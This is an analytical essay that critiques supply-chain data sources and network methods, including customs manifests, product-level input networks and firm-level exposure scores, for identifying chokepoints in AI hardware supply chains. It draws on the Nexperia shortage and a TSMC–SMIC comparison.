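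Exports are even harder to follow. The same rule bars the press from copying the names of foreign consignees from outgoing manifests. If an American toolmaker ships a machine to Taiwan by sea, the public can learn who sent it but not which factory received it. Any data set that relied on these manifests for American trade would have many Taiwanese sellers and few Taiwanese buyers. GSCIP has this pattern, but it is unclear whether it uses American manifests.

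Official rules establish what the United States publishes, but what Taiwan, Japan and South Korea publish is less certain. A high share of their firms appear only as exporters, which suggests that GSCIP's provider lacks import declarations from them. Their governments may still release such records, depending on each country's customs law.

### Domestic sales, licences and rentals

Full customs records from every country would still leave out much of the AI supply chain. O'Clery and colleagues warn that their data covers only sales between countries, so it understates inputs that firms buy locally. Taiwan has many such local sales, because chip plants, packaging lines, substrate makers and server companies work close together there. When TSMC packages processors it has made, there is no sale to record between the two steps.

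The gap may grow as NVIDIA's suppliers expand in Arizona and Texas, because sales between the two states don't go through customs. Recorded trade would then fall even though NVIDIA still depended on the same firms.

Customs records cover physical goods, so they omit software and services. NVIDIA downloads design software under licence and sends TSMC its finished design as a file. TSMC can then ship the chips directly to an assembler. The shipping record would name TSMC and the assembler, but it might not name NVIDIA, which designed, ordered and paid for the chips. Cloud rentals are also missing from customs records because only data crosses the border.

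Other records can fill some of these gaps. Every sale in the table below could have a bank payment record, but that record would not show what was sold, and a single bank's data would include it only if both firms were clients.

| Sale | Customs declaration | Public US manifest | VAT record | Company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flown from South Korea to Taiwan | Yes, in both countries | No | Often only within a total for foreign trade | Probably, but without volumes |
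| Server racks trucked from Mexico to Texas | Yes | No | None in the United States | Possibly |
| Package substrates sold within Taiwan | No | No | Yes, if the tax office collects individual sales | Possibly |
| Design software licensed by one American firm to another | No | No | None in the United States | Possibly |
| Accelerators rented from a foreign cloud company | No | No | Often without a traceable seller | Large deals, if the parties announce them |

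A government can find more supply-chain links by compelling firms to answer a survey, but researchers who rely on existing records will miss some.

### Checks to run before any analysis

These checks take days rather than months, and each can show that the data is unfit for a particular question.

1. **List the countries that supply their own records**, with imports and exports separate. If the provider won't disclose them, calculate the share of each country's firms that only export. Where it is as high as in Taiwan or South Korea, treat that country's purchases as unknown until a closer look shows otherwise.

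2. **Compare the data with official totals.** For each product and pair of countries, divide the recorded value by the value in Comtrade, the United Nations' public trade database, which BIS used to check trends in its shipping data. If Comtrade has $10 billion of processors going from one country to another and the records have $1 billion, coverage is 10 per cent. An overall average is no substitute, because good coverage of steel can hide poor coverage of chips. (Taiwan appears in Comtrade as "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified".)

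3. **Look up sales that certainly happened**, such as ASML's machines to TSMC and SK hynix's memory to its foreign customers. If ASML's sales to TSMC are missing, any score for ASML has little value.

4. **Measure how much of the trade has no real buyer or seller.** Add up the weight of shipments with a withheld name, then of those in which a freight forwarder takes the place of a party. BIS removed transport companies, which makes the map cleaner but loses the trade behind them.

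5. **Match the most important firms by hand.** BIS could match only 53.6 per cent of the 18 million entities in one vendor's files to those in another's, and most of those matches relied on names, because few entities had a common identifier. Names are risky here. Samsung Electronics makes memory and Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes substrates, and a program that merges them creates a supplier that doesn't exist.

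6. **Separate recorded values from estimated ones.** A value that a vendor calculated from weight and an average price will be badly wrong for accelerators, which cost far more per kilogram than most electronics.

7. **Keep unknown purchases apart from zeros.** In a spreadsheet, a Taiwanese plant that buys no neon looks the same as one whose neon purchases are missing. Label the second kind, then repeat the analysis without the countries that failed the earlier checks. If the top of the ranking changes a great deal, it probably reflects who reports trade more than who depends on whom.

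## Building a product network from what firms buy and sell

O'Clery and colleagues turn GSCIP's records into a network of about 1,200 products by inferring each product's inputs. Trade records don't include the reason for a purchase, so the method compares what different firms buy. If firms that make washing machines buy aluminium panels far more often than other firms do, the panels are probably an input to washing machines. The inferred inputs include tools and packaging as well as ingredients, so those for beer include hops, malt, containers and bottle stoppers. Unlike a standard input-output table, the network therefore counts a chip factory's purchase of a foreign lithography machine in the same way as its purchase of a chemical.

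### Deciding which firms make and buy a product

The first step is to merge subsidiaries that have the same owner and operate in the same country. A company may import cocoa beans through one subsidiary and make chocolate in another, and cross-border records don't show the transfer. Without merging, the cocoa would seem to go to a firm that makes nothing. Subsidiaries in different countries stay separate, so Coca-Cola Japan and Coca-Cola Belgium count as two firms. Firms that share only a financial owner also stay separate, because otherwise Heinz and Duracell would both become part of Berkshire Hathaway.

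O'Clery and colleagues then drop firms that export in five or more of the HS's 21 sections, which are broad groups such as textiles or vehicles. Wholesalers and conglomerates such as Procter & Gamble sell so many unrelated things that their purchases are weak evidence of what goes into any one product. This filter is much too coarse for electronics. A single HS section contains chips, the machines that make them, computers, phones and washing machines, so a company that sells all five can pass. An electronics distributor that buys capacitors and resells them alongside chips also passes, though it makes neither.

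Each remaining firm counts as *making* a product if it sells more of it, by dollar value, than the average seller, and as *buying* a product if it purchases more than the average buyer. These rules exclude incidental trade, such as a chip-maker selling an old forklift truck. They also set a high threshold when a few very large firms dominate a market. If nine firms each sell $1 million of a product and a tenth sells $91 million, the average is $10 million and only the tenth firm counts as a maker. For chips, the inferred inputs therefore depend mostly on the purchases of the very largest firms, and in Taiwan and South Korea those purchases may be missing from the data.

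### The weight of a link

For every pair of products, O'Clery and colleagues calculate a weight for the arrow from a possible input *i* to a product *j*:

*A*(*i*, *j*) = (share of makers of *j* that buy *i*) / (share of all firms that buy *i*).

A weight above 1 means that makers of *j* buy *i* more often than firms in general do. The paper illustrates this with invented figures for washing machines. The last column of the table gives the highest weight each input could reach, which it would have if every washing-machine maker bought it.

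| Input | Washing-machine makers that buy it | All firms that buy it | Weight | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium panels | 80% | 25% | 80/25 = 3.2 | 100/25 = 4 |
| Cardboard boxes | 90% | 95% | 90/95 = 0.95 | 100/95 = 1.05 |

More washing-machine makers buy boxes than panels, but boxes get the lower weight because nearly all firms buy them. The weighting is designed this way to find inputs specific to a product. As a result, it can understate the risk from a disruption, because an input that more than half of all firms buy can never reach a weight of 2, even if production would stop without it.

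The weight therefore measures how specific an input is rather than how badly a firm needs it. Suppose 60 per cent of chip-makers buy a special plastic wafer tray and 30 per cent have recorded purchases of photoresist, while 0.5 per cent of all firms buy each product. The tray gets a weight of 120 and the photoresist 60. But any competent plastics firm could probably mould the tray, and the photoresist may have a lower weight only because some purchases are missing from the records.

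The formula also leaves out the sellers of the input. It uses only the buyers of *i* and the makers of *j*, so aluminium panels would have the same weight whether they came from one supplier or a thousand. An analyst studying denial needs the number of suppliers and has to add it from other data.

### Two thresholds and the problem of coincidence

Before analysing the network, O'Clery and colleagues remove weak links. By default, they keep a link only if its weight is at least 2 and at least two firms both make *j* and buy *i*. They also drop any link for which those firms' transactions add up to less than $1,000. Of 1,228 products, 1,207 remain connected to one another in the main network.

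Raising the weight threshold removes inputs that are only slightly more common among a product's makers than elsewhere, while requiring more supporting firms removes links that rest on little evidence. In practice, the network loses links quickly as the required number of firms rises but changes much less as the weight threshold rises.

Purchases by two firms are weak evidence that a good is an input to a product. Suppose 40 firms make a product and 1 per cent of all firms buy some unrelated good. If purchases were random, two or more of the 40 would buy it 6 per cent of the time. Two buyers out of 40 is 5 per cent, which gives a weight of 5 and passes both thresholds. With 1,000 such goods, the product would gain about 60 false inputs. Requiring five supporting firms would remove nearly all of them, but would also leave any product with only four makers without inputs. A product with a single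 maker already has none under the default test.

Fessina, Tacchella and Zaccaria (2025) deal with coincidence more directly in *Product-level value chains from firm data*. They used Italian customs records from 2007, which cover practically every importer and exporter in the country, and kept about 59,000 firms that both imported and exported. They linked one product to another by counting the firms that imported the first and exported the second. A firm counted as an importer of a product only if the product took up a larger share of its imports than of all firms' imports, and they applied the same rule to exports. A small specialist can pass that test, whereas O'Clery and colleagues' rule favours large firms because it compares dollar values.

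Fessina and colleagues then generated 1,000 random versions of the data, in which each firm traded about as many products as it really did and each product had about as many traders. They kept a link only if far more firms supported it in the real data than in the random versions, after correcting for the roughly 25 million pairs they tested. The average number of links per product fell from 845 to 91. The comparison also reduces the problem with conglomerates without dropping them. A firm that imports 200 products and exports 100 creates 20,000 possible links, but it creates about as many in the random data, so it does little to help any of those links pass the test.

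Fessina and colleagues' test seems better than a fixed threshold of two firms, and it isn't specific to Italy. Their data are less suitable for AI hardware because they cover one country, leave out domestic trade and predate the use of EUV machines in chip factories. The researchers argue that the network still captures something general, because scores based on it help predict economic growth in other countries. That is reasonable evidence about manufacturing as a whole, but it doesn't show that the inputs listed for processors are right.

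### Pumps and screws at the centre

O'Clery and colleagues find that their network divides into three large groups of products: machinery and metals, chemicals and food, and textiles. Textiles are the most isolated. Machinery tends to need many inputs, while components, plastics and packaging go into many other products.

O'Clery and colleagues identify chokepoints by betweenness, the count of paths that run through a product. Betweenness is high for pumps and steel, but also for screws, plastics, and cartons and other packaging, even though the method is designed to play down common inputs. The formula excludes only goods that more than half of firms buy. If 20 per cent of all firms buy a kind of carton, it counts as an input to any product where at least 40 per cent of the makers buy it.

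O'Clery and colleagues do not single out accelerators or memory. This is not necessarily an error. Screws go into more products than data-centre processors do, so a shortest path between two random products is more likely to go through a screw. But the top of this ranking is therefore of little use to someone who wants to govern compute.

The country results should be read with similar care. O'Clery and colleagues took the 50 products with the highest betweenness and counted how many of them each country specialises in exporting. Germany came first, followed by Italy, Austria, Denmark, Czechia and China, with the United States ninth. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where much of the AI supply chain is located, are outside the top ten.

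The paper says that countries producing such inputs control chokepoints, but its measure does not support that claim. The measure counts a country as specialised in a product if the product makes up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. If screws were 0.2 per cent of Austria's exports and 0.1 per cent of the world's, Austria would qualify even if it sold only 2 per cent of the world's screws. Germany, Italy and a dozen other countries could also qualify. Specialisation is a useful sign of what a country is good at, but it is not evidence that the country has the near monopoly it would need to deny others the product.

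### Dense links among chip products

To check that the network reflects real supply chains, O'Clery and colleagues looked at 26 products that other researchers had connected to semiconductors. The list comes from *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, a study for the OECD by Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues (2023), and includes hydrogen, boron, photographic chemicals, vacuum pumps, lenses, microscopes, chip-making machines and chips. If the method works, the network should have many links among these products.

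They measured this with a modularity score, which compares the links inside a set with the number one would expect by chance:

*M* = (1/*m*) × Σ (*X*ᵢⱼ − *Out*ᵢ × *In*ⱼ / *m*).

The sum runs over all pairs of products in the set. *X*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* links to *j* and 0 otherwise, *Out*ᵢ is the number of products that *i* is an input to, *In*ⱼ is the number of inputs to *j*, and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. Subtracting the second term prevents a set from scoring well merely because it contains products, such as plastics, that are linked to nearly everything.

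The chip products and a set of products for electric-vehicle batteries each scored far higher than 100,000 random sets of the same size. The paper puts the probability of getting such scores by chance below one in 10²⁶ for each set. Those figures must come from a curve fitted to the random scores, since 100,000 draws are too few to measure such small probabilities directly. The large gap is still good evidence that the method finds real structure.

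The test was also fairly easy to pass, because a random set might contain unrelated products such as carpets, bananas and watches. Chemicals and machinery already form dense groups in this network, and the chip products split into a chemicals cluster and a machinery cluster. A harder test would compare the chip products with random sets that have the same mix of chemicals, machines and instruments. If the chip products still stood out, it would be clearer that the links are specific to chips.

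Even a harder test would not rank the 26 products by importance, so it would not help a government decide which ones to watch. The modularity score describes the whole set, and it ignores the weights because *X* is either 0 or 1. Adding a link from hydrogen to microscopes would raise the score as much as adding one from photoresist to chips if the products had the same numbers of links.

### Agreement with two other networks

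No complete list of true inputs exists to check the network against, so O'Clery and colleagues compared it with two others. The first is AIPNET, which Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues built by prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as described in *AI-Generated Production Networks* (2024). For each product, they repeatedly prompted the model to describe up to 20 related inputs and uses. The model tended to produce nonexistent customs codes, so they matched its descriptions to official ones by similarity of meaning. They then prompted it again about each proposed pair and removed those it classified as unrealistic. The version with four-digit codes has 1,190 products and 48,212 links.

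AIPNET lists what a production process should need, so missing customs records don't affect it. Fetzer and colleagues found that it agreed somewhat with American and Mexican input-output tables, and that the agreement weakened as they randomly rewired more of its links. But it can only contain what the model learned from text, and that text may not have included trade secrets or unusual tools.

O'Clery and colleagues' network has four times as many links as AIPNET, with the largest differences in food and chemicals. The two networks agree fairly well on which products are complicated to make, with a correlation of up to 0.68 between their input counts for each product. The specific inputs matter more for finding chokepoints, but the networks agree much less on those, with a correlation between their links of about 0.35 at best.

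O'Clery and colleagues also tried looser definitions of makers and buyers, and the ones they chose agreed best with AIPNET. If that agreement influenced their choice, the correlation of 0.35 slightly overstates how well their method performs.

The second comparison uses the rules of origin in NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. These rules specified which inputs a manufacturer had to get within the area to trade its product there tariff-free. A watch, for example, qualified only if its movement, strap and case all came from member countries. Conconi, Puccio and colleagues (2018), in *From Final Goods to Inputs*, converted the rules into a network of inputs and outputs. The correlation with this network is only 0.15.

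That low figure is probably not very damaging. Trade negotiators wrote the rules to decide who should pay tariffs, and Conconi and colleagues note that such rules are highly susceptible to capture by industry. About 90 per cent of the rules came from an earlier agreement, signed in 1988. Whether an input is on the list, even a crucial one, may depend on whether its American makers lobbied for protection. Neither comparison can show whether a particular link, such as the one from a specialised gas to memory chips, is correct.

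### Which exports countries add next

O'Clery and colleagues also asked whether the network could predict which products countries would start to export. A country that makes garments might move upstream into textile machinery, because it has customers for the machines and people who know how they should work. A country that makes metal panels and plastic parts might move downstream into washing machines. For each product a country lacked, they took the 40 products most strongly linked to it in one direction and calculated the share that the country already had.

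In the main version of the test, a country counted as lacking a product if its exports of that product per person were below 5 per cent of the world average in 2016, and as having added it if they were above 10 per cent by 2021. Among the 100 countries with the most complex industries, about 3.6 per cent of the missing products appeared in those five years. Links in both directions helped predict which ones, but the upstream model did better. Under some definitions of a new export, it ranked a product that appeared above one that did not nearly 80 per cent of the time.

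The paper calls upstream links "backward" in its abstract but "forward" in its discussion. They are backward linkages in Hirschman's sense.

This result is about economic development and doesn't show that upstream inputs are more critical. If countries that sew garments often start to make sewing machines, the two industries have something in common, but a garment factory might still manage if one supplier of sewing machines stopped selling. If anything, an input that many countries learn to make is a poor candidate for a chokepoint.

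The predictions also worked best when O'Clery and colleagues included links supported by only one firm. That makes sense for predicting exports, because two products can require similar skills even if neither is an input to the other. But such a link would mislead someone tracing a supply chain, so including single-firm links can improve export predictions while making the network less useful for finding inputs.

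The result may still be slightly useful in compute governance for judging how long a denial policy is likely to remain effective. A country with a large chip industry has the customers and expertise to make its own chip tools, so by this logic it is more likely than most to start exporting them. But in this test, exports of basic cleaning equipment would count as a success just as much as exports of advanced lithography machines.

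### Four-digit codes and pooled years

O'Clery and colleagues identify products by four-digit HS codes, which are broad for this purpose. The heading for integrated circuits covers AI processors, memory and the cheap controller in a washing machine. The heading for vacuum pumps, which chip factories need, also covers household fans and cooker hoods. Gallium shares a heading with beryllium, chromium and several other metals. So if the pump heading has high betweenness, fans could be the cause, and a link from the gallium heading to chips might have nothing to do with gallium.

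Haramboure and colleagues found that the top five economies accounted for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, but that exports were even more concentrated in some narrower categories, such as memory chips and certain chip-making machines. A network built from four-digit codes could therefore hide the concentrated markets that a search for chokepoints is meant to find.

Broad product codes may blur the difference between upstream and downstream, as well as between individual products. Fessina and colleagues measured whether the products in their network form a hierarchy, with each one a step above its inputs. With about 5,000 six-digit products, the hierarchy was weak but clearer than in random networks. With four-digit codes, it was no clearer than in random networks whose products had the same numbers of links. The same may not hold for GSCIP, which covers many more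 countries.

O'Clery and colleagues chose four-digit codes because a six-digit network would have many more links to estimate and fewer firms to estimate each one from. This is a problem for chips, because few firms make them. It seems less serious for other products, since Fessina and colleagues managed to use six-digit codes with about a thirtieth as many firms.

Because the data pools three years, the network also has one fixed list of inputs per product and can't show whether the American export controls changed what Chinese chip-makers bought. It also averages across places. O'Clery and colleagues note that batteries, for example, may have different supply chains in the United States and Asia. If Chinese and Taiwanese factories now rely on different machines, the network will combine them into one list of inputs that doesn't match what either group uses.

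### The washing machines that went into chips

O'Clery and colleagues found a link that illustrates several of these problems. Washing machines appeared as an input to semiconductors, when one would expect the reverse. They attribute this to semiconductor firms buying washing machines to strip out the chips during the chip shortage of 2022 and 2023. If they are right, the purchases were real and necessary, but only as an emergency measure. In a network that pools three years of data, such a link looks the same as a permanent one.

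The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it sounds. The paper cites a Bloomberg story, which The Star also ran as *Chip-starved firms are scavenging silicon from washing machines* (2022). In it, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, described one large industrial conglomerate, which he didn't name, that was taking chips from washing machines for its own modules. With the default threshold, one conglomerate could have created the link by itself only through subsidiaries in two countries.

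Another possible explanation is that some companies make both products. Samsung Electronics sells memory chips and washing machines, which are in the same HS section, so these two products alone would not trigger the filter for conglomerates. If its Korean business imported washing machines from factories abroad while exporting memory, the method would treat the washing machines as a possible input to the memory. Someone with access to the data could test this by removing every firm that also sells washing machines and checking whether the link remains.

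## Measuring a firm's exposure to suppliers several steps away

The nodes in O'Clery and colleagues' network are products, so it can't show what would happen if a government cut off one particular company. Much of American export policy targets particular companies. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations, and exporters need extra licences to deal with them. Inomata and colleagues describe export controls as the overlap of a list of sensitive goods and a list of restricted users, with the intended use as a further condition. A product network helps with the list of goods, but for the list of users an official needs to know which firms buy from a given chip-maker, directly or through others. A product network can't show this because its "integrated circuits" node combines that chip-maker with all its rivals.

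Analysts also have difficulty deciding which affiliates to count as part of a listed company. Under the older American rule, restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally distinct foreign subsidiaries, unless officials listed those as well (Federal Register, 2025). A listed firm could therefore buy through a new company set up abroad. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms, so two listed owners with 25 per cent each would be enough. Exporters then had to find out who owned their customers. The department suspended this "Affiliates Rule" in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Even under the older rule, an analyst needs ownership data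 to identify the companies through which a listed firm might buy.

### Three steps to a link weight

Inomata and colleagues propose a method called Risk Exposure Mapping, which measures how much one named firm depends on another, however many steps apart they are in the supply chain. It takes the links between firms from FactSet and their weights from input-output tables. The paper explains the procedure using the example of a Japanese carmaker that buys electrical parts from three suppliers in Japan, two in Germany and one in South Korea.

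1. **Input coefficient.** In the American input-output table for 2017, each dollar's worth of cars contains 1.51 cents' worth of electrical parts, so the coefficient is 0.0151. Inomata and colleagues use the American figure for Japan too, because they assume that an industry's techniques are much the same everywhere. A car, they point out, has one engine and four tyres wherever it comes from.

2. **Source-country share.** An OECD table that links 76 economies shows where Japan's car industry gets its inputs. Among the three countries in the example, Japan accounts for 98.8 per cent, Germany for 1.0 and South Korea for 0.2.

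3. **Equal split.** Suppliers in the same industry and country share that country's portion equally.

The weight of a link is therefore

*w* = *a* × *s* / *n*,

where *a* is the input coefficient, *s* the country's share and *n* the number of suppliers there.

| Supplier's country | *a* | *s* | *n* | Weight of each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.0151 | 0.9882 | 3 | 0.004974 |
| Germany | 0.0151 | 0.0099 | 2 | 0.000075 |
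| South Korea | 0.0151 | 0.0019 | 1 | 0.000028 |

Each Japanese supplier gets about 66 times the weight of a German one, and would even if a German firm made the one part that the carmaker couldn't get elsewhere. The country shares also aren't specific to electrical parts. The OECD table has only 45 industries and puts cars and their electrical parts in the same one, so 98.8 per cent is Japan's share of everything that its car industry buys from car and parts makers.

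Gaps in FactSet also affect the shares, because Inomata and colleagues calculate shares only among countries where FactSet lists a supplier. If FactSet had missed the three Japanese firms, Germany's share would have risen from 1 to 84 per cent.

The assumption that firms in an industry buy the same mix of inputs is doubtful even within one country. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) uses data on nearly all the supply links among 243,399 Hungarian firms. For each pair of firms in the same industry, it measures how much of their spending went to the same supplier industries. If one firm spends half its budget on metals and half on chemicals, and the other spends everything on metals, the overlap is 0.5. Among makers of computers, electronics and optical products with more than 35 suppliers, the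 average overlap was only about 0.34. In simulations of how production losses spread, using industry averages in place of the firms' real links gave errors of up to 37 per cent.

Their data had 86 industries and the American table has about 400, so firms within one American industry should be more alike. But the American average is still a weak guide to what a very unusual firm like TSMC buys.

### From single links to an exposure score

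To measure dependence on a distant supplier, the method multiplies the weights along each path and then adds up the paths. Inomata and colleagues give an example with invented weights, in which an American carmaker depends on a Chinese chip-maker. The chip-maker supplies a Korean electronics firm, with a weight of 0.5. The electronics firm's products then reach the carmaker by two routes. One goes through a second Korean firm and an American parts maker, with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The other goes straight to the parts maker and on to the carmaker, with weights of 0.1 and 0.4. The exposure score is

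(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.014 + 0.020 = 0.034.

Now suppose the Chinese chip-maker owns the first Korean firm. Inomata and colleagues then drop the link between the two and start counting from the Korean firm:

(0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.028 + 0.040 = 0.068.

Ownership removes the factor of 0.5, so the score doubles. Real weights are much smaller, so the effect would be much larger. Removing a link with a weight of 0.0002 would raise the score 5,000-fold. The score would also cover everything the Korean firm makes, not only the Chinese chips inside. That is reasonable for studying coercion, because an owner can order a subsidiary to stop selling, but it is then risky to rank suppliers that own their customers alongside suppliers that don't.

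Adding up paths in this way is the calculation that economists do with input-output tables, but with firms in place of industries. If *W* is a grid of link weights, with suppliers as rows and customers as columns, the exposure scores without ownership are

*W* + *W*² + *W*³ + … = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The inverse is called the Leontief inverse, after the economist who developed input-output analysis. Subtracting *I* removes a firm's own product, which is not an exposure. In the example, the 0.020 from the three-link path comes from *W*³, and the 0.014 comes from *W*⁴. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi note in *Production Networks* (2019) that an entry in the inverse accounts for walks of every length from a supplier to a user. The sum stays finite if the weights of each customer's suppliers add up to less than 1, as they do when a firm's inputs cost less than its output is worth.

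Inomata and colleagues' study of chip-makers counts supply paths of up to five links. If every firm's inputs came to half the value of its output, longer paths would account for only about 3 per cent of a firm's total exposure. But a supplier connected to the firm only through six links would still get a score of zero.

Since the weights are shares of cost, the score is roughly the value of the distant supplier's product in each dollar of the final one. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi describe a model in which such a score predicts lost output, where firms spend a fixed share of their revenue on each input and can use somewhat less of one that becomes scarce. In that model, with a score of 0.034, halving the chip-maker's productivity would cut car output by about 2.3 per cent. But if each car needs one of those chips and half the chips are missing, half the cars don't get built. The exposure score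 therefore has the weakness that Akimitsu found in cost shares, and multiplying the shares along a path doesn't remove it.

### The Nexperia shortage

Inomata and colleagues first apply the method to a chip shortage of late 2025. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, had bought Nexperia, a Dutch maker of car chips, in 2019. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule brought Nexperia under American restrictions too. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September 2025, citing national security. Nexperia then stopped exporting chips to its main customers on the Chinese government's orders. The restrictions had eased by November. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

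Of the major carmakers, Volkswagen had the highest exposure to Nexperia's Chinese operation. The researchers traced 104,303 paths from that operation to Volkswagen's American arm, and two of them accounted for 98 per cent of the exposure (63.7 and 34.4 per cent). The exposure of Toyota's Kentucky plant was spread more evenly across its paths.

Volkswagen's two main paths go through the same unnamed Chinese supplier and differ only in its industry code, which is "car supplies" in one and electrical parts in the other. FactSet often gives a firm several codes without showing how its activities fit together, so the method assumes that each of a seller's activities supplies each of the buyer's. A firm with two activities that sells to one with three gets six links. The two paths may therefore describe a single trading relationship, and the 104,303 paths certainly represent a smaller number of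 separate routes for chips. The result is more useful to Volkswagen because it has only one supplier to investigate.

The larger of the two paths has a more serious problem, because its code for the Chinese supplier, 423120, is the code for wholesalers of car parts. Inomata and colleagues write that they leave wholesalers and retailers out of the network, because these firms don't transform goods, and link the wholesalers' suppliers directly to their customers. Yet almost two-thirds of Volkswagen's score comes through a wholesale code. American input-output tables count a wholesaler's mark-up as its output, not the goods it resells, so the weight of that link doesn't measure parts. Without that path, the other would account for about 95 per cent of the remaining score. The finding about the Chinese supplier would still hold, but Volkswagen might no longer rank first.

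The score is also very small. The weights along the largest path multiply to about 0.000014 (0.00021 × 0.065), and all the paths together add up to about 0.00002. Inomata and colleagues caution that scores don't convert directly into transaction values, but as a very rough guide, a cost share of that size would mean less than a dollar's worth of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips in a $40,000 car.

A shortage of such cheap parts was enough to stop production. On October 29, the European carmakers' association warned that plants were running on dwindling reserves and might have to halt within days (Transport Topics, 2025). Mercedes-Benz had enough chips for the short term, but Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico on October 28, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Honda halts production at Mexico plant amid chip shortage* (2025). The exposure score doesn't account for reserves or the time it takes to approve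 another chip, so it couldn't have predicted which plant would stop first. One shortage is weak evidence, but the order of the stoppages doesn't support Volkswagen's top ranking.

The case also raises doubts about treating ownership as control. Wingtech owned Nexperia, but the Dutch government could take over its headquarters, and Beijing could halt exports from its Chinese plant. Yicai Global reported in September 2026 that the Chinese business was rebuilding its own supply chain, and by November Nexperia was suing Wingtech and Nexperia China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). A map based on shareholdings would still put all three companies in one sphere of influence, so for denial it is more useful to know which government can give orders to each factory.

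### TSMC's and SMIC's suppliers and markets

The second application is closer to AI hardware. Inomata and colleagues compare TSMC with SMIC, a leading Chinese foundry. For each foundry, they add up the exposure scores of all firms in a chosen industry within five links of it, then break the total down by country. They look upstream at metal refiners and equipment makers, and downstream at car and computer makers.

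| Industry | TSMC's exposure | SMIC's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Metal refining (upstream) | More than half in China, with some in Japan and the United States | Overwhelmingly in China |
| Chip-making and test equipment (upstream) | About 65 per cent in Taiwan; the rest includes American and Japanese firms | In China, even more concentrated than TSMC's is in Taiwan |
| Cars (downstream) | Very high in China | Highest in the United States, then China |
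| Computers (downstream) | Highest in the United States | Highest in the United States |

Inomata and colleagues see fairly separate Chinese and Western supply chains upstream, apart from TSMC's reliance on Chinese metals. Downstream, they see the chains cross, as American manufacturers appear to use SMIC's older kinds of chip. The result for computers is the closest their analysis gets to AI, but the industry codes don't separate servers from personal computers, so it isn't possible to tell how much of TSMC's exposure involves accelerators.

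The downstream pattern may partly reflect FactSet's coverage, which includes more than twice as many firms in the United States as in China. When the method divides a country's share among its suppliers, listing more suppliers doesn't raise the country's total. There is no similar limit for customers, so if the downstream scores use the same weights, each additional American customer in the database adds to the American total.

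The metals result is also hard to interpret because the industry may include copper. Inomata and colleagues link China's share to its dominance in refining rare earths. They label the industry as excluding copper and aluminium, but the title of the code they use excludes only aluminium. Chip factories use copper for wiring, so China's share could reflect copper as much as gallium or rare earths.

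The equipment result is the most troubling for finding chokepoints. TSMC can't print its finest circuits without ASML's EUV machines from the Netherlands. Inomata and colleagues interpret the foreign part of TSMC's exposure as leading-edge equipment, and suggest that a substantial portion can still be sourced within Taiwan. But a share of exposure doesn't show what can be sourced there. Even if two-thirds of the weight belongs to replaceable parts, TSMC still can't do without the foreign supplier if one machine in the remaining third has no substitute. An official who used the figure to plan export controls could easily conclude that the Netherlands hardly matters.

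### Possible reasons for the equipment result

Inomata and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their data but don't use them to explain Taiwan's 65 per cent. Any link between the two is an inference, and some of the weaknesses are much more plausible explanations than others.

The best candidate is the treatment of machinery as investment. FactSet records a chip-maker's purchase of a machine, but Inomata and colleagues state that such a purchase has no input coefficient, and that a link with zero weight cuts off every path through it. TSMC's purchases from ASML would then add nothing to the score, and Zeiss, which supplies ASML's optics, would lose its path to TSMC through ASML.

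A share can hide this completely. Suppose a hypothetical factory spends $90 on foreign machines and $10 on spare parts and repairs, and $6.50 of that $10 goes to local firms. With the machines included, 6.5 per cent of its equipment spending is local. If the machines count as zero, the local share becomes 65 per cent, so a firm that relies heavily on imported machines could appear to get most of its equipment at home. A chart of shares would not show that most of the spending had disappeared. Only someone with access to the data could calculate the real effect.

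Other statistics record the missing purchases. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* (2006), a manual from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), describes "capital flow tables", which show the industries that acquire fixed capital for their own use. The first covered 1963. Inomata and colleagues considered similar tables, but found their industries too broad and saw no clear way to combine the two kinds of weight. Combining them is difficult because a factory uses up its photoresist within weeks but can use a scanner for many years. Its spending on scanners is high while it expands and may then fall to zero, though it depends on the machines just as much. One could spread the price over a scanner's working life, but the result would still be a share of cost.

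Inomata and colleagues also mention that repair and maintenance, which count as ordinary inputs, could stand in for machine purchases. That seems promising for EUV, because the machines need regular servicing. But it would probably give too much weight to the country where the service engineers work, which for TSMC is largely Taiwan.

Another plausible cause is that the paper counts a foreign subsidiary in the country where it operates, not in its parent's country. ASML and other foreign toolmakers have subsidiaries in Taiwan. If FactSet lists one of these as TSMC's supplier, dependence on a Dutch or American company will look like dependence on Taiwan. Inomata and colleagues explain this rule and list the definition of residence among the things that affect their results, but they don't say whether it affects this one. This would be easy to check by assigning every subsidiary to its parent's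 country and recalculating the shares.

The OECD table's broad industry categories may also push the result towards Taiwan. Inomata and colleagues acknowledge that the table is coarse and can give inappropriate weights to international trade. The country shares describe machinery in general, so TSMC receives the same shares as a Taiwanese firm that makes cheap circuit boards, provided both have suppliers in the same countries. This also weakens the claim about SMIC, because a high Chinese share may just be the average for China's whole electronics industry, which would make it poor evidence that SMIC can equip its own factories.

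Inomata and colleagues include supplier relationships from FactSet even if they have ended, which adds to the doubt about SMIC. An American toolmaker that stopped selling to SMIC because of export controls could still be in the network as its supplier. This makes the method poorly suited to showing how far the two supply chains have separated.

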